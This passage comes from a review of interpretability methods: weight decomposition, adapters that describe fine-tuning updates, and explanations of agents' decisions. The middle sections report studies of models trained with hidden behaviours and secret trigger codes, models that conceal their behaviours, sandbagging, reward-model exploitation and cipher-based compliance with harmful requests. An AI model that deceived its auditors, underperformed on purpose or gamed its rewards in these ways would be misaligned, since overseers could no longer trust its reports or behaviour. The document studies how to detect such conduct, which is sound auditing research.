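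The table gives the model's loss when the pieces replace the original weights. Only the first row includes Δ. The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
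| Values of g used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The row for pieces with g above 0 matters most to anyone who wants a short explanation, because it uses only the roughly 205 pieces per position that the model supposedly needs. Using only these pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and perplexity from about 15 to 19. The reduced model still writes text that resembles the original's, but it predicts no better than the original did after 12% of its training, so the short explanation misses much of what the model learned later.

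The adversarial results are worse. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model worse than one that guesses uniformly at random.

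The researchers expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust, though they cannot say how much robustness is enough. They argue that someone who removes pieces for a practical reason, such as erasing knowledge of biology, is very unlikely to remove one of the disastrous combinations. That is a reasonable defence of an occasional edit, but it gives less support to the larger aim of merging explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. The merged account is right only if pieces that are unimportant on one input don't interfere on that input.

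Repeating the decomposition from a different random start also gives different pieces. The researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces. There may be many equally good ways to split one network, so disagreement between runs does not necessarily mean that either is wrong. Still, it would be unwise to treat any one piece as *the* mechanism for something.

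### Transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate one layer of a model. It has a much wider middle section, in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers study these units, called latents, instead of the layer's own neurons.

In VPD's main comparison, the researchers replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, with either transcoders or VPD pieces. With the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, and this held for three ways of counting units. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because its training targeted the model's final output, while each transcoder was trained only to copy the activations of its layers.

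The researchers then trained transcoders on the final output too, and VPD's lead disappeared. One set with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had trained on the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received the slightly wrong activations that the other transcoders produced. Transcoders trained on the wrong activations did badly on the original ones. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. The likely reason for the difference is that output-trained transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors, whereas VPD's pieces are parts of the original weights and go through the original calculation.

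Transcoders also tend to split one broad latent into several narrow ones when more latents are available. In one test, the number of latents they used grew almost in proportion to the number available. But when the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of pieces, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count used in that test.

VPD's pieces are not clearly easier to understand than ordinary transcoder latents. To test this, researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a piece, plus one that does not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD's pieces did about as well as the latents, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

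### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction under random and adversarial masks, which left 150 pieces. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influences the others and traced the largest influences backward from the output.

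One main pathway starts at "princess". Pieces in the first layer respond to the word, and one of them also responds to women's names. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to the position of "lost", where another piece raises the probability of "her". When the researchers removed that last piece from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his". The other main pathway starts at "lost", where it detects a verb and raises the probability of pronouns in general.

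The researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, so the reduced model had to work only when all the other pieces were switched off. Six pieces were then enough, nearly all from the same two pathways. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. They also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". These results alone don't establish that the six pieces are the explanation.

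But with adversarial masks on the remaining pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote the right word, but they do not suppress the many other pathways that promote different words. Under the same kind of test, the set of 150 gave "her" a probability of 0.443, which is much higher but still below the original. The researchers did not try to work out what all 150 do. They suspect that a lot of earlier research on circuits has the same flaw, because it also looked for small sets of parts that work when everything else is switched off.

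The matching sentence about a prince gave 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The six-piece version for "his" includes pieces that are active in both male and female contexts. Those six pieces also predict "his" when run on the princess sentence. This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless the text indicates a woman, which a list of its predictions alone would not reveal.

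### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has only one role, changing its U should change what the model does in that role and nothing else. In the small matrix from the start of this section, piece B has U = (1, −1). Replacing this with (0, 3) changes all four weights of the matrix, making its rows (2, 2) and (5, −1). The input (1, −1) now gives (0, 6), but (1, 1) still gives (4, 4).

The VPD researchers tried this on emoticons. They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond weakly or not at all to the same character in ordinary text. They replaced the U of one piece with a vector that raises the probability of the letter "o". They predicted that the model would then complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face, and otherwise behave as before. A rule that put "o" after every colon would not work, because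 most colons are not part of emoticons.

The edit changed the emoticons as intended. To measure its side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's output with the original's on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each emoticon's opening character, and on general text wherever the piece had no importance. They also compared the hand edit with low-rank adapters trained to make the same change. An adapter trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the edit near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on both measures.

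For this task, ordinary training gave the better result once there was enough data. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons. The decomposition still helped the adapters, because the researchers used its emoticon piece to find the training examples. Hand editing may be more useful where labelled examples are scarce, or where someone needs to know exactly what an edit changes. Like ROME, hand editing adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, but V comes from the decomposition rather than from prompts about a chosen fact.

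### Decomposing only what is of interest

Fully decomposing a network takes a lot of compute, and much of it goes to parts of the model that a given user does not care about. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) presents targeted decomposition, which uses less compute by finding only the parts that matter on a chosen set of texts.

Vigouroux and Sharkey train on both the chosen texts and general text, because the chosen texts exercise only some of the directions in which activations can vary. With the chosen texts alone, the pieces could take any values in the other directions, and removing one would have unpredictable effects on other texts. On the chosen texts, the pieces must reproduce the output under adversarial masks, without relying on Δ. On general text, Δ stays fully on and covers everything the pieces do not. They also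 penalise importance on both kinds of text, which lowers the pieces' importance outside the chosen texts.

One experiment applied the method to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using the same four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. The method found 1,638 pieces for about 7% of the computation. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On English and on other programming languages the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the model mostly repeated "the". Deleting all 1,638 pieces would also affect the model on other text, since many of them are used there too. But some are highly specific, such as one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing pieces like this made the model worse at CSS while leaving its performance on other languages almost unchanged.

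Vigouroux and Sharkey also worked with a 12-layer model and two lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Programmers usually use these abbreviations, and the model had memorised both. The method found 248 pieces for the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one abbreviation erased the model's memory of it, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Removing pieces found by training on the two lines alone had heavy side effects.

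Vigouroux and Sharkey then exchanged the U vectors of matching pieces, without further training. If V determines what a piece responds to and U determines what it adds, the model should complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It did, including in the middle of ordinary code, and on most other text the divergence stayed below 0.1. This is stronger evidence than the erasure, because the decomposition was trained for clean removals but never for exchanges. They chose the two pairs of pieces in advance and report that they tried no others.

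Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the target was easy, since it consisted of two short sequences, each with a fixed ending. Another concern is that a model may have two mechanisms for the same job. The penalty on importance favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ, so an engineer who deletes the visible pieces may not have erased the knowledge. To look for such cases, they compared the damage from removing a piece from the full model with the damage from removing it when only the important pieces were running. If the damage to the full model is much smaller, something else in it is probably doing the missing piece's job. They found no sign of this for the two lines of Python, but some for CSS. In a toy network that they had trained to do one task twice, the decomposition missed many of the duplicates.

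The targeted method merges pieces that always act together on the chosen texts, so its pieces are not simply a selection of those from a full decomposition. In the four-layer model, the two Python lines activate 1,708 of VPD's pieces, but the targeted method describes the same lines with 77. How finely the method divides the model therefore depends on which texts someone chooses.

### Larger models and other users

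The 12-layer model, the largest in this work, has 85 million parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to activations and back. GPT-J, in which Hase and colleagues tested fact editing, has six billion, and Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that VPD would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle a frontier model. Targeted decomposition needs less compute, but no one has yet shown that it works at that size. Another obstacle is that the VPD researchers' diagrams of influence show how strongly one piece affects another on one input, but not the function that connects them. Without that function, it is hard to predict what the pieces will do together on a new input.

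All the uses described in the four papers are by researchers. For VPD, a language model wrote the labels for the pieces, and a language model also judged how coherent they were. These scores do not measure whether a person working with the decomposed model could use the pieces to predict its behaviour or decide when to overrule it. The nearest practical use may be a narrower one that the VPD paper suggests, which is to decompose only the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. This would concentrate the effort on what fine-tuning changed.

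## Describing what an update to the parameters changed

People who use an AI system often notice its parameters only when an update changes them and the system stops behaving as they had learned to expect. If the firm lowers the delivery robot's w from 10 to 7 and changes nothing else, an engineer can tell the dispatcher exactly which choices will differ.

An update to a network can change billions of weights at once, too many for anyone to read through. One approach converts the weight difference, which is the updated parameters minus the original ones, into a description in words. Another runs the old and new versions in the same situations and shows people what each one does.

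### Training a model to describe its own update

Developers usually update a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) present Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune many copies of one model, making a chosen change to each. They then train a single low-rank adapter that can be added to any of the copies to make it answer a question about its own change.

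The researchers plant the changes because nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary update, which would make it impossible to grade the answers. In the main experiment, each copy learned to bring up one topic, but only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. For example, when asked whether language models are smart, one copy compared them to star basketball players. With a wrong code or no code, it answered normally. The researchers made 4,760 copies, each with a different topic. They used 4,660 to train the adapter and kept 100 for testing.

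Training looks for the adapter A that minimises

loss(A) = (1/n) Σ L(Mᵢ + A, q, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n training copies. Mᵢ + A is copy i with the adapter added, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer for that copy. L measures how improbable the correct answer is:

L = −Σ log P(next token of yᵢ, given q and the earlier tokens of yᵢ)

If the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, L is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. L would be 0 if both probabilities were 1. Training changes only A, not the copies. The question is the same every time, so it contains no clue to the topic. Only the weight difference varies from copy to copy, so an adapter that does well on new copies must be getting the answer from the effects of that difference.

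A language model compared each answer with the true topic and scored it on a five-point scale. On the 100 test copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, answers to the same question averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another language model guessed the topic from the copies' replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. When the 20 questions included the secret code, the guesses were about as good as the adapter's answers. The adapter is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't have the code.

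The adapter also worked on some changes unlike those in its training. When an invisible character at a random place in the message replaced the code, the score was still 4.58. All the training copies had rank-one weight differences, but the adapter also worked on higher-rank updates. It did well on updates to all of Gemma3-4B's weights and less well on updates to all of Qwen3-4B's.

The method can reveal a model's hidden topic, such as basketball, but it could not find the code that triggers it. When Goel and colleagues trained a version to name the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They tentatively suggest that this task may be inherently harder. A network can recognise a code without storing it in a form that is easy to recover, much as a website can check a password while keeping only a scrambled version.

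A more serious failure appeared when the researchers changed the kind of update. They fine-tuned another set of copies on invented news stories, 100 stories for each headline, without ever showing a copy the headline itself. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 of these copies, learned to state the headline. The researchers then tried each adapter on the other kind of copy:

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
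|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None (question only) | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on kinds of update other than the one it was trained on. The researchers attribute this to the small and uniform training sets. Each of these copies had only one change, whereas a real update may change many things at once, and the person who receives it usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

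It is also unclear whether the adapter uses the weight difference itself or the activations that the difference changes when the model runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes Weight Oracles, which are language models trained to take raw weights as input, but the reported results are for small networks.

### Wider training, and false reports

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this narrowness with a larger model and more varied changes. They fine-tuned 682 models, most of them from Llama-3.3-70B, in eight categories. One model introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, another always chose the cheapest home, and others answered questions correctly only when given a password. Most of the main tests used an adapter trained on six of the categories.

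The researchers also added a training stage meant to reduce invented reports. After the first stage, which works like Diff Interpretation Tuning, the adapter produced several reports on held-back models, and a language model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The researchers then paired good reports with worse ones and used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to make the better report in each pair more probable.

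The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting one country's interests, and not to confess to them. An auditing agent, itself a language model, questions each model with the help of one tool, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if any guess is right, even if the other nine are false. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the other tools that look inside the model.

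Some reports described behaviors but not their cause. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. With the adapter, the model's reports described 16 of the 52 habits the researchers checked for, compared with 2 without it, but none mentioned the habits' shared aim. Another test used nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The procedure identified the compliance in 57.8% of attempts, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

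False reports are a larger problem. Two of the test models were sandbaggers, which deliberately did worse than they could. With the adapter added, 33.0% of their responses claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the responses from comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger and these rates held, only about 19% of such claims would be true. Even the true claims usually had the details wrong. A typical claim was that the model would fail questions about current events unless it received a password, which resembles the adapter's training examples more than the tested models' behaviour. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned models of this size to use as a control.

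An adapter's reports depend on its training examples as well as on the update it is describing. When the researchers added the adapter to the original model, which has no update to describe, many of the reports described behaviours from the training set that the original model does not have. Training examples can also make an adapter miss behaviours. Including harmless role-play models in the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on a group of badly behaved AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm.

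More varied training does not fully solve the problem that Goel and colleagues found. In tests on Qwen3-14B, increasing the training categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on new models of the same general kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important of their changes. Even a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. This suggests that much of the information is already available inside the fine-tuned model, and that the adapter mainly gets the model to put it into words.

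### Side effects that nobody planted

Both of these methods learn from changes that researchers made on purpose. But fine-tuning a model on ordinary customer-service conversations may unintentionally make it more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied updates of this kind by downloading 213 fine-tuned adapters that others had published for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, including medical and translation models.

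Nobody had recorded how these updates affected safety, so the researchers measured the effects. They gave each model 1,523 harmful or risky prompts in 13 categories, and a language model scored every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift in a category is the updated model's average score minus the original's. For example, a rise from 1.50 to 1.75 for fraud is a shift of 0.25, which counts as "slightly riskier". Shifts smaller than 0.08 count as "largely unchanged", and those of 0.60 or more as "substantial". On average, responses became riskier in most categories, but responses to requests to infringe copyright became safer in both model families. In many categories the updates differed from one another by more than the average shift, so readers would learn little about any one update from a general warning that fine-tuning weakens safety.

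Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the describing adapter. With the earlier design, a layer of the network computes

h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, W₀x is what the original layer would output, Δh is what the update adds, and BAx is what the describing adapter adds. The last term depends on x but not on Δh, so the adapter has no direct access to what the update does in that layer. The new design, the delta-aware introspection adapter, computes

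h = W₀x + B[A₁(W₀x), A₂(Δh)]

After the two signals are rescaled, A₁ compresses one, A₂ compresses the other, and B combines the results. This works only if Δh can be computed separately, which is possible when the update is itself an adapter.

The researchers tested whether the models could classify their own shifts. They compared the two designs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Each number below averages eight scores, covering two models, coarse and fine labels, and two accuracy measures.

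| Method | New updates | New categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| Earlier adapter design | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Always the most common training label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |

The last column is the most relevant to someone checking an unfamiliar update for an unfamiliar problem. In that test, the delta-aware adapter chose correctly between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 56.3% of the time on Qwen, where always giving the most common label would have scored 48.4%. On Gemma it barely beat the constant answer, scoring 51.9% against 51.0%. The probe did nearly as well overall and was better when only the categories were new, so an adapter is hardly worth using if one only needs a label.

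Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report. To test this, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compare the old and new responses and write ten reference reports for each update and category. Both designs produced reports closer to these references than the updated models did without an adapter, and the delta-aware design did best in all six comparisons. But GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the reports, so anything it tends to overlook could be missing from the references without lowering the scores of reports that also miss it.

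In another experiment relevant to faithfulness, the researchers paired updates that made the model safer in some category with updates that made it riskier. While the model was answering, they replaced Δh from one update with Δh from the other. If the answer depends on the update, it should move toward the other model's answer. It generally did with the delta-aware adapter, but with the earlier design the effects were smaller and sometimes in the wrong direction. In all ten pairs, both models had answered correctly under 50 different wordings, so the experiment does not explain how wrong answers arise.

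### Showing the old and new behaviour side by side

Someone who wants to know whether an update helped could also watch both versions, but it is hard to choose what to watch. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested four choices in an online experiment. They recruited 308 people and excluded those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check, which left 280 for the analysis.

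Participants trained an agent that moves around a small grid. It gains 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a new policy by choosing, from a small set made in advance, the one that agreed most often with the participant's corrections so far. Some of these updates made the agent worse, and the participants knew this could happen.

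What they saw next depended on their group:

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board chosen at random |
| High contrast | 73 | Both policies on a board where their scores differed most |

The control group received every update automatically, while the other participants could accept or reject each one. The researchers then checked whether the chosen policy was the better one, both on the board the participant had corrected and on average over a fixed set of 18 boards.

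Over the 18 boards, the high-contrast group chose best. Its advantage was largest for harmful updates, which it judged correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group. People who saw the familiar board accepted more than half of the harmful updates, understandably, because the system had picked each update to fit corrections made partly on that board, so the update was likely to look good there. On the familiar board, the same-board group did better, recognising 89.8% of helpful updates against 77.7%.

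The comparison with the control group needs care because its members made no choices, so their results show what happens when someone accepts every update. About 65% of those updates improved the average score, which means that accepting everything is right fairly often but also lets through every harmful update.

After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The high-contrast group chose the agent most often, though the difference was statistically significant only against the random-board group. In the high-contrast group alone, participants who chose the agent had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. This is some evidence that the group's trust was better calibrated to what the agent could do. But the analysis compares agents only with one another, so it does not show whether each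 agent would have outplayed the person deciding. The researchers also measured trust only once, at the end.

The final agents of the high-contrast group scored 9.77 on average over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. Despite these differences, overall satisfaction was similar in the three groups that saw demonstrations, and the same-board group gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who chose a display by asking users what they liked could easily have chosen the same-board display, which let most harmful updates through.

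A high-contrast board can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 6 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. The average score falls by about 0.6, but the board with the greatest contrast shows an improvement. Finding that board also requires a score that reflects what the user wants. Everyone in the experiment used the same published scoring, but a developer who had such a score for a real user could compare the averages and reject bad updates without asking anyone. Without such a score, the system would have to choose demonstrations by some other rule, such as showing situations in which the two policies act differently.

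### Access, and noticing a wrong description

Building a describing adapter requires the original model's weights and many fine-tuned copies of that model. Yoshida and colleagues trained their adapter for Gemma on only 73 copies, while Goel and colleagues used thousands. Applying the finished adapter to another update takes little compute, but it also requires the updated weights, and the update must come from the same original model. Developers, outside auditors with access, and anyone who works with openly published models can do this. Customers of a closed model can only read what the developer chooses to share. Reading a description takes no special skill, but none of the three adapter papers tests whether reading one helps people predict the updated model's behavior.

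Demonstrations don't require access to the weights, but the old version must still be available. They suit a game that someone can watch in a few seconds. A language model's behaviour is spread over too many conversations to watch, so someone has to summarise it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model can do this by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. This method needs only ordinary access through the developer's interface, and it is good at finding broad differences, such as changes in tone or length. It can find only differences that appear in the answers, so the results depend on the choice of prompts. People still need to check the important findings.

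A false description in words may look just like a true one. To test a claim that the model now refuses fewer requests about fraud, readers can give such requests to both versions. They can also run the adapter on the original model. If the same claim appears there, it probably doesn't describe the update. Tools that compare two networks' internal features can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that they can list a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the network represents it, and recommends treating such findings as hypotheses.

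Omissions are harder to notice. A reader of the 16 habits that Shenoy and colleagues uncovered could not tell from them that another 36 were missing. Demonstrations can also mislead by omission. They show accurately how both policies behaved, but a viewer may wrongly assume that the policies behave the same way elsewhere. Watching them on another board may correct this, but only if the problem occurs on that board. Reading the weight difference has its clearest advantage when a behaviour is hidden behind a secret code, because a demonstration would probably never show it.

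A description could suggest where to look, and a demonstration could then test that description. If the dispatcher reads that her robot now accepts more risk to save time, she can ask to see the old and new versions on a street with a dangerous junction. The AuditBench agent already does something similar when it uses the adapter's reports to guide its questions, but Solomon and colleagues gave their participants demonstrations without any description of the change.

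## Explaining a single decision of an agent

A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" has only the photograph to go on, so an explanation can point to the ears or the whiskers. An agent's decision also depends on what it expects to happen later. A driving agent may change lanes on an empty road because it has to turn off in a kilometre, which nothing in its current view shows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) points out that such expectations can matter as much as current observations, or more. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) adds that designers define an agent's goal only indirectly, through rewards. Its strategy can therefore surprise people even when it is the best one for those rewards.

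People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind, and naming it shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) demonstrates this with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among plans that programmers wrote and labelled with conditions. One of these agents can get coffee from a kitchen, the office of a colleague called Ann, or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, its own card was available, Ann was out, it prefers the kitchen to the shop, and it prefers its own card to a colleague's. If the question is why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, the answer is only that its own card was available and it prefers that one.

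A trained network contains no written plans, so we need other methods to explain its choices. Suppose a robot taxi reaches a junction where its Q-values are −8.3 for the ring road and −9.0 for a shortcut past a school. Both are negative because its designers used only penalties. It takes the ring road because that Q-value is higher by 0.7.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. To make one, a researcher changes one part of the input, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves:

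saliency of a part = |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Here, s is the real situation and s′ is the same situation with that part changed. If the agent has no Q-values, the researcher measures the change in the action's probability instead. Repeating this for every part gives the whole map. The table shows what might happen if we removed two things from the taxi's view.

| Part removed | Q-value of ring road | Q-value of shortcut | Choice |
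|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8.3 | −9.0 | Ring road |
| Rain | −6.3 | −7.0 | Ring road |
| School sign | −8.3 | −8.1 | Shortcut |

To explain why the agent chose one route over the other, the researcher should measure how much each input changes the gap between the two routes' Q-values. Removing the school sign changes the gap by 0.9 and reverses the choice, while the rain affects both routes equally and changes the gap by 0. A saliency map for the ring road's Q-value alone would highlight the rain, which changes that value by 2.0, and leave the sign dark.

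How the researcher changes the input also matters. Blanking out a patch of pixels can produce a picture unlike anything the agent met in training, so its reaction may reveal little about its ordinary decisions. To avoid meaningless patches, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) altered whole objects in a simple strategy game in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, or changed an object's health by 30%. Redundant inputs are also a problem, as redundant weights are. If two signs warn of the same school, removing just one may not change the agent's decision.

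Even an accurate map shows only which parts of its input the agent is sensitive to, and the viewer has to infer why. A highlighted school sign could mean that the taxi avoids schools, or that it uses the sign as a landmark. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps for agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game. If the taxi avoids schools, for example, moving the school to the ring road should make it take the shortcut. They tested claims about Atari games this way and concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers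 still typically make maps of a few decisions by one agent and interpret them by eye.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition shows which kinds of future reward favoured the chosen action. The designers first divide the reward into types, such as time and risk. In training, the agent receives a separate number for each type after every action, and it learns a separate Q-value for each type c:

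Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the expected future reward of one type if the agent takes action a now and then follows its usual policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total across types. Anderson and colleagues' agent had a separate network for each type, but the types can also share most of one network. Researchers first used this design to speed up learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a driving simulation, an agent with separate Q-values learned about as well as an ordinary one.

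The taxi's Q-values might divide like this:

| Type of reward | Ring road (chosen) | Shortcut (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Risk | −0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Comfort | −1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Energy | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | −8.3 | −9.0 | +0.7 |

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the last column a reward difference explanation. The entries add up, so dividing the credit among them does not require Shapley values.

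An agent with many types of reward would produce a long column. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. We find this set by adding the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage, which is 2.0 here. Risk alone gives 1.5, which is too little, but risk and comfort together give 2.5. Energy is therefore not needed, and the explanation is that the ring road takes longer, but its lower risk and greater comfort outweigh the delay.

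Both reasons are necessary here, since the total would be −0.3 without comfort and −0.8 without risk. If energy had also been +1.0, though, comfort would not have been necessary, because risk plus either comfort or energy would have been enough. The explanation would then have omitted one of two equally good reasons.

Reward decomposition is faithful to how the agent chooses, because the agent does add up these numbers to pick an action. But the numbers are predictions and can be wrong. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game sometimes attacked its own side while exploring during training. After training, it did so only when it had no other option, yet its Q-values still included penalties for such attacks, even for actions aimed at enemies. The researchers called this paranoia. The bars would have shown a reader the agent's expectations accurately, including penalties that were not going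 to occur.

The method also has to be built into the agent before training, and the numbers don't show which events they come from. A passenger who sees that the shortcut scores −2.0 for risk still doesn't know the reason is a school. Some methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) link the explanation more closely to events by dividing the Q-values according to the types of situation the agent expects to reach, but the user has to define those types in advance.

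### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes something that didn't happen. It may describe a situation in which the agent would have acted differently, or what would have followed if the agent had taken another action in the same situation.

When we explain a decision by changing the situation, we usually look for the smallest change that alters the agent's choice. In the taxi example, that change is removing the school sign. Anyone with access to the agent can easily check such an explanation by running the agent in the altered situation. It is harder to decide which change is smallest, because that depends on how size is measured. For example, removing a child from the road changes far fewer pixels than stopping the rain.

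For agents that see images, a second network can generate the altered picture. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) did this for the games Pacman and Space Invaders. One of the Space Invaders agents was deliberately prevented from seeing the laser cannon it controlled. In scenes generated to make this agent do the complete opposite, the cannon stayed where it was. An attentive viewer could take this as a clue that the cannon's position didn't matter to the agent. Generated scenes can also show situations that the agent could never reach from its current one, which later methods such as *RACCER* (2023) try to avoid.

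Singh and colleagues generate the altered scene from the agent's experience. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. They train a reverse world model on the same experience played backwards, so that it predicts the earlier scene from the later one. When a user says which action the agent should have taken, the forward model predicts the scene that would have followed. The reverse model then uses that scene to generate an earlier one that could have led to the action. This shows the user what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to do what the user wanted, and the user may be able to rearrange them to match. The generated scenes are less reliable for situations unlike those in the agent's training.

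Counterfactuals about outcomes keep the situation the same and change the agent's action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents one such method, COViz. In a simulated highway, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps (seven in the paper's studies), and shows the result next to what the agent really did. If there are too few steps, the simulation ends before the action's consequences appear, for example before a taxi reaches the school it is driving towards, while too many steps let later events unrelated to the choice affect the outcome.

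COViz shows consequences but doesn't explicitly explain why the agent chose an action. A bad consequence of the rejected action is the agent's reason for rejecting it only if the agent expected that consequence. Reward decomposition complements COViz by showing what the agent expected, but it doesn't show what would actually have happened. In two studies, Amitai and colleagues asked people to rank an agent's preferences, such as speed over keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants who saw both kinds of explanation understood the agent better than those who saw only one.

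Most of this work uses simple environments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still described applications of counterfactuals to agents as limited to settings like grid worlds and Atari games. Many of the methods also assume a short list of possible actions. But a steering angle, for example, can take any value, so there is no obvious second-best action to simulate. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to solve this problem.

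### Causal chains

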